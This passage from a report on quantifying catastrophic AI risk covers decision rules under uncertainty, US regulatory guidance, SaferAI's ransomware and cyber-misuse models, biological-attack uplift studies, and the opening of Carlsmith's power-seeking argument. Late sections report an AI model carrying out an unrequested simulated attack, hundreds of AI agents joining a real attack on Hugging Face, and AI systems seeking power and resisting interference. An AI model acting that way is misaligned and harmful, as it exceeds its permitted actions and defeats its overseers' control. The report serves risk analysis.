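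The safeguard considered earlier removes the risk and costs $100 million a year. The developer values the harm at $10 billion, so the safeguard breaks even at a risk of 1%, the same as the limit. The developer doesn't know whether the true risk is above or below 1%, so whether it should buy the safeguard depends on the decision rule it adopts.

### Expected loss and required confidence

To minimise expected loss, the developer multiplies each possible loss by its probability, adds up the results and picks the option with the lowest total. Without the safeguard, the expected loss is about 2.1% of $10 billion, or $209 million, so the developer should buy it. The best argument for this rule is that someone who follows it over many decisions will usually lose the least in the long run.

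The usual objection to averaging is that a catastrophe may leave no long run over which results could average out. Defenders reply that people who especially fear large losses can give those losses extra weight before averaging. A more practical problem is that the verdict depends on the upper limit of each input's range. If neither input could exceed 50%, the mean would fall to 0.6% and the safeguard would no longer be worth buying.

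A regulator could instead require 95% confidence that the risk is below 1%. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, calls this kind of rule a reliability constraint. The developer is only 78% confident, so it fails. To pass, it would have to make the risk about 11 times smaller. This rule requires no price on the harm, and it is less sensitive to the top of the range. Capping both inputs at 50% would raise the developer's confidence only to 87%, so it would still fail.

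However, the rule doesn't account for how far the risk might exceed the limit. A model with a 4% chance of being certain to cause a catastrophe, and no risk otherwise, would pass with a mean risk of 4%. A model with a 6% chance of carrying a 1.1% risk, and no risk otherwise, would fail with a mean below 0.07%. The regulator can fix this by limiting the mean as well. The regulator also chooses the confidence level, and the developer would pass if that were only 75%.

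### Worst cases and regret

Under maximin, the developer compares only the worst outcome of each option. Without the safeguard, the worst case is a 100% risk and a $10 billion loss. With it, the worst case is the $100 million price, so the developer should buy it. Maximin appeals mainly because it requires no probabilities. Farber reports that even Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle, has endorsed it for some catastrophic risks, with guardrails.

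The objection to maximin is that the developer would pay $9.9 billion to remove a risk that might be one in a million. Precaution can also have a catastrophic worst case. If withholding the model left grid companies unable to find the flaws in their own systems, a catastrophe would be possible under either option, and maximin would give no reason to prefer one over the other.

Farber prefers a softer version called α-maxmin, in which the decision-maker gives a weight α to the worst expected result and 1 − α to the best. Suppose the developer accepts its two log-uniform distributions but has no idea how the inputs are related. The mean risk could then be anywhere from 0.1% to 7.2%, and the developer should buy the safeguard if

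α × 7.2% + (1 − α) × 0.1% > 1%,

which is true when α is above about 13%. Only a very optimistic developer would decline. Farber likes the method because officials have to answer just three questions: which best case is plausible enough to consider, which worst case is, and how optimistic to be between them. But no evidence can show what α should be, and deciding what is "plausible" brings a rough judgement of probability back in.

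Critics also consider this kind of caution irrational. In a classic experiment, one urn holds equal numbers of red and blue balls and another holds an unknown mixture of the two. Most people prefer to bet on the known urn, whichever colour they are given. This is inconsistent, because if less than half the balls in the unknown urn are red, more than half must be blue. Farber replies that the caution makes more sense outside the laboratory, where the urn might also contain green balls. Similarly, if two models of a danger have completely different implications, the truth may differ from both.

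Regret is the difference between the loss from the option chosen and the loss from the option that would have been best. Under minimax regret, the developer chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret. Its regret from declining the safeguard is largest if the risk is 100%, at $9.9 billion. Its regret from buying is largest if the risk is one in a million, at just under $100 million, so it should buy. This rule is attractive because it counts wasted precautions as well as disasters.

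A well-known flaw of minimax regret is that adding a bad option can change the choice between the others. Suppose the safeguard costs $4 billion and the risk is either zero or 100%. The largest regret is $6 billion without the safeguard and $4 billion with it, so the developer buys it. Now add a third option, an aggressive marketing campaign without the safeguard, which would earn $3 billion if the model is safe and lose $12 billion if it is not. The largest regrets become $6 billion without the safeguard, $7 billion with it and $8 billion for the campaign. The developer now declines the safeguard because of a plan that it also rejects. A defender can reply that a real opportunity does change what the developer gives up by being careful, but that defense applies only to real opportunities, which is a reason to leave out options the developer would not seriously consider.

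| Rule | Comparison without and with the safeguard | Most the developer should pay for it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at the median risk | $10 million and $100 million | $10 million |
| Expected loss | $209 million and $100 million | $209 million |
| Minimax regret | $9.9 billion and $100 million | $5 billion |
| Maximin | $10 billion and $100 million | $10 billion |

Under the 95% confidence rule, a developer that cannot afford the safeguard may not release the model, so the rule sets no maximum price. At $100 million, every rule except the median supports buying the safeguard. The other rules give different answers only above $209 million, so a team should check whether its rules conflict at the safeguard's price before arguing about which one is right.

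### Robust decision making

Robust decision making (RDM), developed largely at the research organisation RAND, begins with the available strategies instead of a forecast. Its users look for a strategy that does acceptably well across many possible futures, even if it is not the best in any of them. They repeat four steps:

1. Propose several strategies and define what would count as failure.
2. Use a computer model to run each strategy over hundreds or thousands of futures, each with different assumptions.
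3. Search the results for conditions that the failures have in common.
4. Revise the strategies to cope with those conditions, and run them again.

The developer could define failure as a yearly risk above 1% and spread 10,000 futures evenly across the orders of magnitude of its two inputs. Releasing the model to the public fails in 22% of them. If supplying only vetted customers makes criminals ten times less likely to get past the safeguards, that strategy fails in 5.6% of the futures, and in all of those both inputs were above 10% before the vetting.

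The team therefore adds a rule. Outside testers regularly attack the safeguards, and the developer suspends the service if the results show that the first input is above 10%. If the tests are reliable, no failures remain. But the developer suspends the service in a third of the futures, and five out of six suspensions are unnecessary. In the next round, the team could also require evidence before a suspension that the second input is above 10%, for example from trials of AI-written attacks on copies of grid control systems. The developer would then suspend the service in a ninth of the futures, and half of the suspensions would be unnecessary.

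Considering other scenarios would expose different weaknesses. Suspending the service would not stop someone from using a stolen copy, so the developer also needs to protect the model from theft. Keeping the model off the market could also fail if a rival released an equally capable one and grid companies had no similar model to defend themselves with.

The strongest argument for RDM is that people who disagree about probabilities may still agree on a strategy. The main objection is that probabilities still matter, because a strategy that fails in only a few futures may fail in the most likely ones. The 5.6% is a share of the futures the team chose to run.

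Analysts can work backward to find how likely the bad futures would have to be to change the decision. In the developer's model, the $100 million safeguard is worth buying if there is at least a 4% chance that both inputs are above 10%, with the team's other beliefs unchanged. Someone who puts that chance at 5% and someone who puts it at 50% should both buy the safeguard. Whether the chance is at least 4% is much easier to settle than the exact risk. This method doesn't help with futures that are missing from the model, and the simulations are worth the effort only if the developer has several real options.

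### The dismal theorem

The developer's losses cannot exceed $10 billion. If losses have no upper limit, the expected loss can be infinite, and comparing costs with benefits no longer works. Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that this could happen with climate change, and called the result the dismal theorem.

A distribution has a fat tail if the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially as they get more extreme. Weitzman argues that limited experience tends to produce such tails, because a few observations of ordinary events can't show how widely the extreme ones are spread. So an analyst has to average over all the plausible spreads, including very wide ones.

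His climate example shows how modest uncertainty about an input can become enormous uncertainty about the result. The eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide is roughly

1.2°C ÷ (1 − *g*),

where *g* measures how strongly warming reinforces itself. If *g* is 0.88, the warming is 10°C. Adding 0.067 to *g*, an estimate of the effect of gases that warming releases from soils and other natural stores, raises it to 22.6°C. Weitzman assumed a 1% chance of more than 20°C within about two centuries, while stressing how crude the figure was.

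A fat tail is not enough to make the expected loss infinite. People must also find extreme poverty bad enough. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gives a simplified version. Let *c* be consumption, and suppose that near zero its probability density is proportional to *c*ᵏ. A smaller *k* means a fatter tail. Well-being falls toward minus infinity as *c* approaches zero, at a speed set by η, a measure of risk aversion greater than 1. Expected well-being is finite only if

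*k* + 2 − η > 0.

The table works through his two examples.

| | *k* = 1.5, η = 2.5 | *k* = 1, η = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Each further tenfold fall in consumption is less likely by a factor of | 316 | 100 |
| It is worse by a factor of | 32 | 316 |
| Its share of the expected loss, relative to the previous fall | 0.1 times | 3.2 times |
| Total expected loss | Finite | Infinite |

In the last column, each deeper collapse adds more to the total than the one before, so the sum never settles.

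Nordhaus objects to the assumption that zero consumption is infinitely bad. It implies that society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10²⁰, whereas real societies accept tiny risks of disaster when prevention is ruinously expensive. He also points out that the theorem includes no policies. If no policy can prevent the worst outcomes, they may not affect which policy is best, however much they add to the expected loss. Finally, he found that the tails in two databases of past economic disasters were not fat enough for the theorem to apply. This last objection is weaker for extinction, because only societies that survived can leave economic records.

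Weitzman's own remedy is to put a finite value on the survival of civilisation, much as governments put a value on preventing one death. The expected loss is then finite, but it depends heavily on that value, which nobody knows how to set. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he cared far more about the basic ideas than about the technical details.

Nordhaus suggests testing whether the decision changes as the analyst includes increasingly extreme events. If the developer ignored every case in which the risk is above 10%, its mean risk estimate would fall from 2.1% to 0.7%, and it would decline the safeguard. Extreme cases therefore change the decision even though the expected loss is finite, which gives analysts of AI catastrophe good reason to study them even if they reject the dismal theorem.

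### The dispute over Circular A-4

American regulators have argued about how to treat such cases in Circular A-4, the White House Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) guidance to federal agencies on regulatory analysis. In the 2003 version, OMB allows an agency that cannot estimate probabilities to present several scenarios, along with any information that helps to judge which is most likely. It also tells agencies to consider doing more research before making a rule when uncertainty significantly affects the conclusion.

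Farber complains that this version does not explain how to construct the scenarios or what to do with them. He recommends that agencies use tools such as α-maxmin and RDM and explain their choice. He would base the new guidance on language for environmental impact statements that many agencies and courts already know. He doesn't think any one method is right for every case, but he prefers imperfect methods to treating catastrophes as peripheral.

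Supporters of the precautionary principle would act before the probabilities are known, and many economists object that this ignores the cost of acting. Farber describes three increasingly strict versions of the principle from Sunstein's work. In the mildest, regulators must take even very unlikely catastrophes into account. In a stronger one, they pay for a margin of safety, as people buy insurance, and the size of the margin depends on its price. In the strictest, they identify the worst case and try to eliminate it. Cost-benefit analysts can accommodate the first two by including catastrophes and risk aversion in their calculations, so the conflict is over the strictest version.

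When OMB proposed a new Circular A-4 in 2023, LawAI (2023), a research institute, supported many of the changes but also wanted agencies to analyse catastrophic and existential risks, including those far in the future, and asked for more guidance on model uncertainty and irreversible outcomes. OMB (2023) issued the final version that November, replacing the 2003 circular. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023), the final version dropped the default assumption that society is neutral toward risk. It also explained how to convert an uncertain loss into the certain loss that people would find equally bad, using 1.4 for the measure called η above.

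That change could matter a great deal for catastrophes. Suppose society faces a 1% chance of losing 90% of its income. The average loss is 0.9% of income, which is the most a risk-neutral society would pay to remove the risk. With η at 1.4, the equivalent certain loss is 3.7%. For a 1% chance of losing 99.9% of income, the average loss is 1.0%, but the equivalent certain loss is 29%. As the possible loss approaches 100%, so does the share of its income that society should pay, which is the problem Nordhaus illustrated with the asteroid.

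President Trump's order of 31 January 2025, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), directed OMB to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 version. Robinson confirms in *Guidance Is Not Enough* that OMB withdrew it. Farber's criticisms of the 2003 guidance therefore apply again. In April 2025, OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) also replaced a companion circular on federal spending programs with the 1992 version.

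Uncertainty can also lead an agency to leave numbers out. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency said it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of certain air pollution limits while it considered other methods. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) explains that the agency thought its earlier figures had conveyed too much certainty. Publishing a wide range would also have addressed this. If only the costs have a dollar value, readers may treat the benefits as zero.

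### Waiting and reversible steps

So far we have assumed that the developer chooses only once. If it can learn more later, an option that lets it change course may be better than one with a higher expected value today.

Suppose the safeguard is not available and open release would bring benefits worth $250 million a year for ten years. The expected loss is $209 million a year, so immediate release has an expected net gain of about $41 million a year, or $410 million in total. But the developer cannot take the model back after publishing it for download.

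Now suppose a one-year study would reveal which factor-of-ten band the first input falls in. The expected yearly losses in the three bands are $565 million, $57 million and $6 million. A developer that waits gives up the first year's $41 million, but then releases the model only if the study finds one of the lower bands. Its expected gain over the other nine years is

9 × ($193 million + $244 million) ÷ 3 ≈ $1.31 billion,

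more than three times the gain from publishing at once.

The developer could earn the extra $41 million, for a total of about $1.35 billion, by offering the model on its own servers during the study and withdrawing it if the study finds the top band. The 2023 version of Circular A-4 encouraged agencies to learn in a similar way, through pilot projects and rules that generate data.

A reversible trial could still cause a catastrophe, which nobody could reverse. In the top band, the chance of this happening during the trial year is 5.7%. Under maximin or the 95% confidence rule, the developer would have to wait. Criminals may also steal a copy of the model during the trial, and customers may come to depend on the service, making it harder to withdraw. Waiting has limits too, because the study may not give a clear answer and a competitor may release a similar model in the meantime.

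Information is especially valuable when harm rises sharply beyond some unknown point. Farber cites an estimate that early knowledge of where such points lie in the climate system could be worth up to 3% of gross world product. If an AI system's danger also rose suddenly at some level of ability, increasing its ability in small steps, with tests in between, would be safer than one large increase.

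### Who has to prove what

When evidence is scarce, the decision can depend on who has the burden of proof. If the developer must show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1%, it fails, because the evidence supports only 78% confidence. If the regulator must show with 95% confidence that the risk is above 1% before it can intervene, it fails on the same evidence, which gives only a 22% probability that the risk is that high.

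Under maximin, a critic needs to show only that a catastrophe is possible, while the developer must show that it is impossible. Minimax regret divides the burden of proof more evenly, because the critic must make a plausible case that the danger is large and the developer must make a plausible case that precaution would sacrifice large benefits. With α-maxmin, a higher α shifts the burden toward the developer.

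Neither side formally has the burden of proof when the aim is to minimise expected loss. In practice, ignorance tends to count against the developer, because high risk estimates that nobody can rule out dominate the mean. In robust decision making (RDM), whoever proposes a strategy, whether a ban or a release, has to look for the futures in which it fails.

Weitzman thought that analysts who leave out the extreme tail should have to explain why it does not matter. Nordhaus replied that the assumptions of Weitzman's theorem are too strong to support such a general shift in the burden of proof. A narrower principle, that the burden should be heavier when a mistake would be harder to undo, does not depend on the theorem. A developer should therefore need much stronger evidence of safety to publish a model for download than to run a limited trial on its own servers.

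## Two assessments of misuse: cyberattacks and biological attacks

Criminals attack computer networks every day, but no terrorist is known to have started an epidemic that killed 100,000 people. Analysts therefore start with very different evidence when they estimate how much AI adds to each danger.

### A baseline for ransomware

In December 2025, SaferAI published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They follow the six steps that its researchers set out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*:

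1. Choose scenarios that represent the danger.
2. Break each scenario into inputs.
3. Estimate the baseline value of each input, with no useful help from AI.
4. Choose measurable indicators of what an AI system can do.
5. Ask experts how each input would change as the indicators rise. The increase over the baseline is the uplift.
6. Combine the inputs by Monte Carlo simulation.

The researchers chose the scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method, then dropping combinations that were unrealistic, too similar to others or unlikely to benefit from AI. The remaining nine range from an amateur diverting a company's invoice payments to a state agency stealing weapons designs. Most are ordinary crimes. The closest to a catastrophe is a state attack on a large electricity company, which would cut off power to about a million customers and cost billions of dollars. The models measure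 all harm in dollars, so their totals leave out deaths.

One model covers gangs of about ten people who hold the data of small and medium-sized companies to ransom. Like the others, it multiplies four inputs:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Nobody has a list of such gangs, so the researchers worked down from a larger group. They assumed that about 700 gangs and individuals rent ransomware from its developers. Roughly 200 of these would be gangs of the right size and skill. Of those, they estimated that 40% go after companies of this size, 40% both lock the victim's files and threaten to publish them, and 29% break in by the route in the scenario. This gives

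200 × 40% × 40% × 29% ≈ 9,

which they rounded to 10, with a 90% range of 1 to 40.

The starting figure of 700 is unreliable because it covers only the assumed customers of eight ransomware suppliers, although the researchers thought about 80 were active. If each of the other 72 had just five customers, the total would be 1,060 and the estimate would rise by about half.

The researchers estimated the number of attempts in three ways. The time an attack takes suggested that a gang could manage about 150 a year. Records of successful attacks suggested 350, and the income a gang would need to stay together suggested 400. The researchers settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500.

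The two higher estimates of the number of attempts are both based on a success rate of about 10%. But the model also includes a separate, stage-by-stage estimate of the chance of success, based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The ransomware model has nine technical stages that can fail, and the best guesses for the chance of success at each stage range from 50% to 90%, which multiply to 6.4% overall. At that rate, the two estimates of attempts would have been about 550 and 630. The number of attempts and the chance of success therefore depend on each other, although the simulation treats them as separate inputs.

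Under the best guesses, 10 gangs make 2,000 attempts a year, of which about 128 succeed technically. The researchers estimated that 30% of victims then pay, which is about 38 companies. If each pays the $100,000 that the gangs in the scenario hope for, the ransoms total $3.8 million a year. This excludes the cost of recovery, which victims face whether or not they pay.

These figures are very uncertain even before AI is added to the model. The model gives one successful attack every 12 years if every input is at the low end of its range, and about 8,500 a year if every input is at the high end. Both extremes are unlikely. A rough calculation that treats the inputs as independent gives a 90% range whose top is about 130 times its bottom. Uncertainty about the number of gangs accounts for more than half of the variance on a logarithmic scale.

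### From test scores to attack rates

The researchers then looked for indicators of AI ability among two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks. They rejected most, often because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on another language model to mark the answers. They kept Cybench, a set of security puzzles ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. Neither benchmark tests persuasion, so for steps such as deceiving an employee or negotiating a ransom, the experts had to infer an AI system's ability from its technical skill.

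The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Using the IDEA protocol, the experts estimated what each input would be if attackers had an AI system that could complete every task up to a given level of difficulty. With ten inputs and five levels, each expert had to supply 50 best guesses, along with ranges and reasons. To limit the work, the researchers didn't ask about stages that already succeeded at least 85% of the time.

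The uplift estimates also depend on how the researchers converted a benchmark score into a level of difficulty. In October 2025, the best result they had for BountyBench came from an OpenAI coding agent that solved five tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 on their scale from 1 (easiest) to 47 (hardest). Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so the researchers treated the agent as able to do the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder.

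In fact, it had failed most of the easy tasks and solved three much harder ones. An AI system with such uneven abilities could help with a difficult stage of an attack but not an easier one, so its position on the scale could overstate or understate its effect on the whole attack.

Human experts estimated the uplift for only one risk model, ransomware against small companies, and their work took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. For the other eight, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate experts. On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. The simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower than the human ones.

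When quantities are multiplied, their errors multiply too. If three quantities are each half as large as they should be, their product is an eighth as large as it should be. This helps explain why the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated ones. If the human experts are closer to the truth, the other eight models probably underestimate the uplift as well.

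Both the human and the simulated experts made some obvious mistakes. One human expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert hadn't noticed the baseline. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less uplift from a more capable AI system, even though their instructions said it could do everything the weaker one could. A reviewer can catch these errors because they break the rules of the exercise, but wrong answers that are consistent are much harder to recognise.

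### How much AI added

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimated that the AI systems of late 2025 raised expected damage above the baseline in seven of nine scenarios. The largest proportional increase was for amateurs who use phishing to divert payments, because AI could already write personalised emails and research their recipients. Estimated damage was higher still with a hypothetical AI system able to do all the benchmark tasks.

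Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by a state and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might slow down or mislead skilled attackers. But part of the fall comes from the way they stated their ranges. For quantities, the simulation uses a distribution whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6.

Suppose a quantity has a baseline range of 1 to 40 and a most likely value of 10, which gives a mean of 13.5. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value at 10 but narrows the range to 8 to 12, the mean falls to 10. Three inputs treated this way would cut the expected damage by 59%, even though the expert predicted no change in any of them. An estimator's overconfidence alone can therefore make AI appear beneficial.

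The researchers also calculated how much each input contributed to the uplift. Because the inputs multiply, they compared logarithms. For example, if AI doubles the number of attackers, raises the chance of success by 50% and increases the damage per attack by 20%, expected damage is 3.6 times as high. The number of attackers accounts for ln 2 ÷ ln 3.6, or 54%, of the increase. The chance of success accounts for 32% and damage per attack for 14%.

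No single input was the largest contributor in all nine models. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest, because the simulated experts expected that gangs would draw police attention and run short of infrastructure if they attacked more often.

The ranges widened as the assumed AI system became more capable. In the human experts' results for ransomware, a few very high outcomes raised the mean uplift so much that more than three-quarters of the simulated draws fell below it. All four inputs contributed similarly to the uncertainty, and learning the true value of any one of them would have left most of it in place.

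The range for the number of gangs is wide because experts disagreed about what keeps people out of the ransomware business. If the obstacle is technical skill, AI could bring in many newcomers. Some experts thought the obstacle was reputation, because newcomers need a supplier to trust them. One well-known supplier used to ask for a deposit of one bitcoin. A better benchmark would do little to settle this, since the disagreement isn't about what AI can do.

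The researchers also assume that attackers can use all of an AI system's abilities and that defenders do not change their behaviour. They defend the first assumption by pointing out that people can still get past the safeguards on leading AI models. A developer with better safeguards could multiply the uplift by the chance that attackers get past them. That chance is the first input in the software developer's estimate. The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions and consider comparisons between scenarios and inputs more useful.

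### Asking experts directly

Critics of the method doubt that multiplying so many estimates is better than asking security experts how much damage they expect in a year if a particular AI system is available. Experts can account for effects that the models leave out: profitable attacks attract more attackers, defenders spend more as their losses grow, and companies can use the same AI system to fix their own security flaws.

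The reactions of attackers and defenders can matter more than the inputs. Suppose AI doubles the chance that an attack succeeds. If nothing else changes, damage doubles. If the higher profits also double the number of gangs, damage quadruples. If companies improve their defences until the chance of success returns to its old level, and no new gangs appear, damage does not rise.

The critics are also unimpressed that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. If experts agree on every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine, and the organisers have decided that for them.

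SaferAI's researchers reply that the experts found narrow questions easier to think about, and that several older studies obtained better estimates by breaking a question into parts. Experts who answer a broad question may each imagine a different attack, so their disagreement is hard to interpret. A single total also doesn't help defenders decide which stage of an attack to block. The researchers accept that treating the inputs as independent is a limitation, but worry that poor estimates of the connections between them could make the result worse.

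The critics have the better case if the aim is to estimate total damage, because the missing reactions could easily matter more than a careful estimate of any one stage. SaferAI's approach is more useful for choosing defences. The two approaches are compatible. The researchers say they want to use direct estimates to check the detailed models but have lacked the time and money, though one direct question would add little work to an exercise that already asks each expert for 50 estimates.

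Analysts can also measure the resources an attack takes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* summarises 2025 work by Rodriguez and colleagues, who drew on more than 12,000 real incidents and identified the steps that take up at least 10% of an attacker's resources. They then measured how much AI reduces the resources needed for those steps. This shows where AI helps attackers most, but to estimate risk, an analyst still has to predict how many more attacks will result.

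### How 2026 has overtaken the inputs

SaferAI's "state of the art" setting represents the AI of October 2025, and some of its benchmark results were older. In the year since, criminals could have switched to newer systems several times. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, completed a simulated attack that nobody had requested in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages don't translate into any of SaferAI's inputs, but they suggest that its hypothetical system at the top of the benchmarks is now a better guide than the "state of the art" setting.

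SaferAI's scenarios also all begin with a person or group that decides to attack. None of them covers what happened in July 2026, when about 700 AI agents took part in a real attack on the AI company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test, according to METR's investigation that August. Jackson and colleagues make the same criticism of established methods of cyber risk analysis, including MITRE ATT&CK, because these were designed around human attackers with fairly stable habits. An analyst could not fix the gap in SaferAI's models by updating the benchmark scores, and would need to add a scenario in which the number of attackers depends on how many agents a developer runs and how well it contains them.

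The baseline is also going out of date. Most of its data come from the years before criminals used AI widely, and as that use spreads, analysts lose the chance to observe crime without AI. Other changes in the market can be as large as the effect of AI. Police disrupted the ransomware supplier LockBit in February 2024, and the average ransom its customers collected fell from about $30,000 that year to about $5,000 in 2025. A fall this large could hide a substantial uplift from AI.

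### Biological attacks: estimating without a baseline

Past biological attacks are too rare for an analyst to start by counting them. Eighty years without a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly risk above 3.7%. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that the absence of recent attacks sets an upper limit on the risk, but this limit is too high to be of much use.

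The Forecasting Research Institute therefore relied on judgement for its 2025 study of AI-enabled epidemic risk, surveying 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. It fell to 0.4% if governments also required companies to screen orders for synthetic genetic material and developers put strong safeguards on their AI models.

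With the minimum of 100,000 deaths per attack, these figures imply at least 300 expected deaths a year at the baseline, 1,500 with the more capable AI, and 400 with both that AI and the safeguards. The safeguards seem to remove more than 90% of the added risk. This estimate is approximate because the median answers to the three questions may come from different experts, and the difference between two medians may not match the change that a typical expert expects.

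Most participants expected AI to reach this level after 2030, but tests with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio indicated that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. If the condition is read literally, it was met, so the experts' estimate for the world in 2025 was 1.5%.

That reading is doubtful because people who expect an ability to arrive in the 2030s will tend to imagine it in an AI system that is also far more capable in other ways. The participants may have given 1.5% as the risk from that imagined system, whereas o3 had the test score without the other capabilities. Their estimate could also be too low if they underestimated how quickly further abilities would follow. Forecasters can interpret the same test score differently, so a conditional forecast is safer when the condition describes what people can do with the AI system.

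Righetti (2025) and Halstead and Righetti (2025) used conditions of this kind. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, they supposed, for example, that AI raised the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and estimated how much this would increase the probability of an outcome such as an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist. A laboratory study could in principle test whether such a condition holds.

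The step from ability to attack is still difficult. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 million people have the relevant education and AI makes another 10% of them capable, which is 1 million people. If one in 10 million of them would attempt an attack in a given year, and 5% of attempts would start an epidemic, the added risk is

1,000,000 × 0.0000001 × 5% = 0.5% a year.

If only one in 100 million would attempt it, the added risk is 0.05%. No laboratory study can distinguish between these rates of intent, and there have been too few attackers to estimate the rate from past cases.

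### What a laboratory trial measured

A randomised trial published in February 2026 tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. The 153 participants used either the internet alone or the internet and language models from mid-2025. They attempted five tasks that together represented the practical work of producing a virus. Four people in the group with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five (6.6%) in the group without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

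The researchers then pooled results from the separate tasks. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (AI reduced the chance of success by about a quarter) to 2.62 (AI more than doubled it). If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly an 85% chance that AI helped at all. They did this analysis after seeing the main result, which is a reason to treat the 1.4 estimate with some caution.

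To convert the interval into a yearly risk, an analyst must decide how success at one task affects the chance of an epidemic. The table starts from the median expert's baseline of 0.3% a year and holds the number of attempts constant.

| Assumption | Yearly risk if uplift is 0.74 | If it is 1.4 | If it is 2.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk rises in proportion to success at one task | 0.22% | 0.42% | 0.79% |
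| An attack requires three such tasks, each with the same uplift | 0.12% | 0.82% | 5.4% |
| As in the first row, but novices cause only a tenth of the baseline risk | 0.29% | 0.31% | 0.35% |

With three tasks, the analyst cubes the uplift, so the top of the range is 44 times the bottom instead of 3.5 times. The 5.4% is probably too high, because a chance of success can only rise by a factor of 2.62 if it starts below 38%, and for some tasks it may start higher. In the last row, the same trial result hardly matters, because most of the danger comes from people who already have the skills. The choice between these rows makes as much difference as the statistical uncertainty, and the trial provides no evidence about which is right.

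An analyst could avoid cubing by using the result for the whole sequence. With four successes against five, the ratio is 0.79, and a standard calculation gives an interval of about 0.22 to 2.8, which would put the yearly risk between 0.07% and 0.85%. Completing the whole sequence is closer to what an attacker would need to do, but so few people finished that one more success in either group would change the ratio noticeably.

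A larger trial, with about 600 participants, would narrow the interval around the uplift of 1.4 to roughly 1.0 to 1.9, but it would reduce the uncertainty in the risk estimate much less. In the simplest case, risk rises in proportion to success at one task. If the baseline could be anywhere from 0.03% to 3% a year, it accounts for about 93% of the variance in that case, measured on a logarithmic scale, so even a perfect measurement of uplift would remove only the other 7%.

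The trial is still important evidence against inferring danger directly from test scores, because AI models of that period did very well on written biology questions but gave novices at most a modest advantage in the lab. This result weakens the case for the 1.5% estimate as a description of 2025. The trial is much weaker evidence about later models, which may give better practical advice, and about users with more experience working with AI. Nobody appears to have published a similar trial of 2026 models.

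### What the data made possible

The cyber analysts had much better evidence about the baseline. They could use police records, company surveys and the accounts of ransomware suppliers to put rough numbers on each part of an attack, and then argue about figures such as the 700 or the 29%. For an epidemic, the baseline was a single judgement that analysts could barely check against the record.

The biological assessment had better evidence on uplift, because its trial compared people with and without AI, while SaferAI's experts had to guess what a benchmark score would mean for a criminal. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* describes similar experiments as the ideal, and they are possible for some cyberattacks, but they are expensive. They are also impractical for the most skilled attackers, since no researcher can run a realistic trial with a state's intelligence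 service. The main argument for asking experts is that experiments cannot measure the effect of AI systems that do not exist yet.

The difference in baselines also affects how soon anyone can discover that an estimate is wrong. If AI doubled the 128 successful ransomware attacks a year in SaferAI's scenario, the increase would far exceed chance variation, and good records would show it within a year. Existing records are not that good because many victims keep attacks secret, and SaferAI had not yet compared its models with incident data, but better reporting could make that comparison possible. If AI raised the yearly risk of a major epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%, there would still be a 74% chance of seeing none in the next 20 years.

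## Assessing loss of control

Analysts of biological attacks could draw on a laboratory trial, but a fully realistic trial of loss of control would itself be the disaster. Analysts have instead broken the argument for the danger into steps and judged each one. Barrett and Baum did not assign probabilities in their fault tree, ASI-PATH. Carlsmith (2021) assigned a probability to each of six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, and dozens of other people have since assigned their own.

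### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and their models of the world are accurate enough to predict what gaining power over people would achieve. He calls them APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). He worries that because money, computing power and influence are useful for almost any goal, an APS system with a badly specified goal may try to acquire them and resist people who interfere.

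Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | All premises true so far | Chance that the chain breaks here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 13% |
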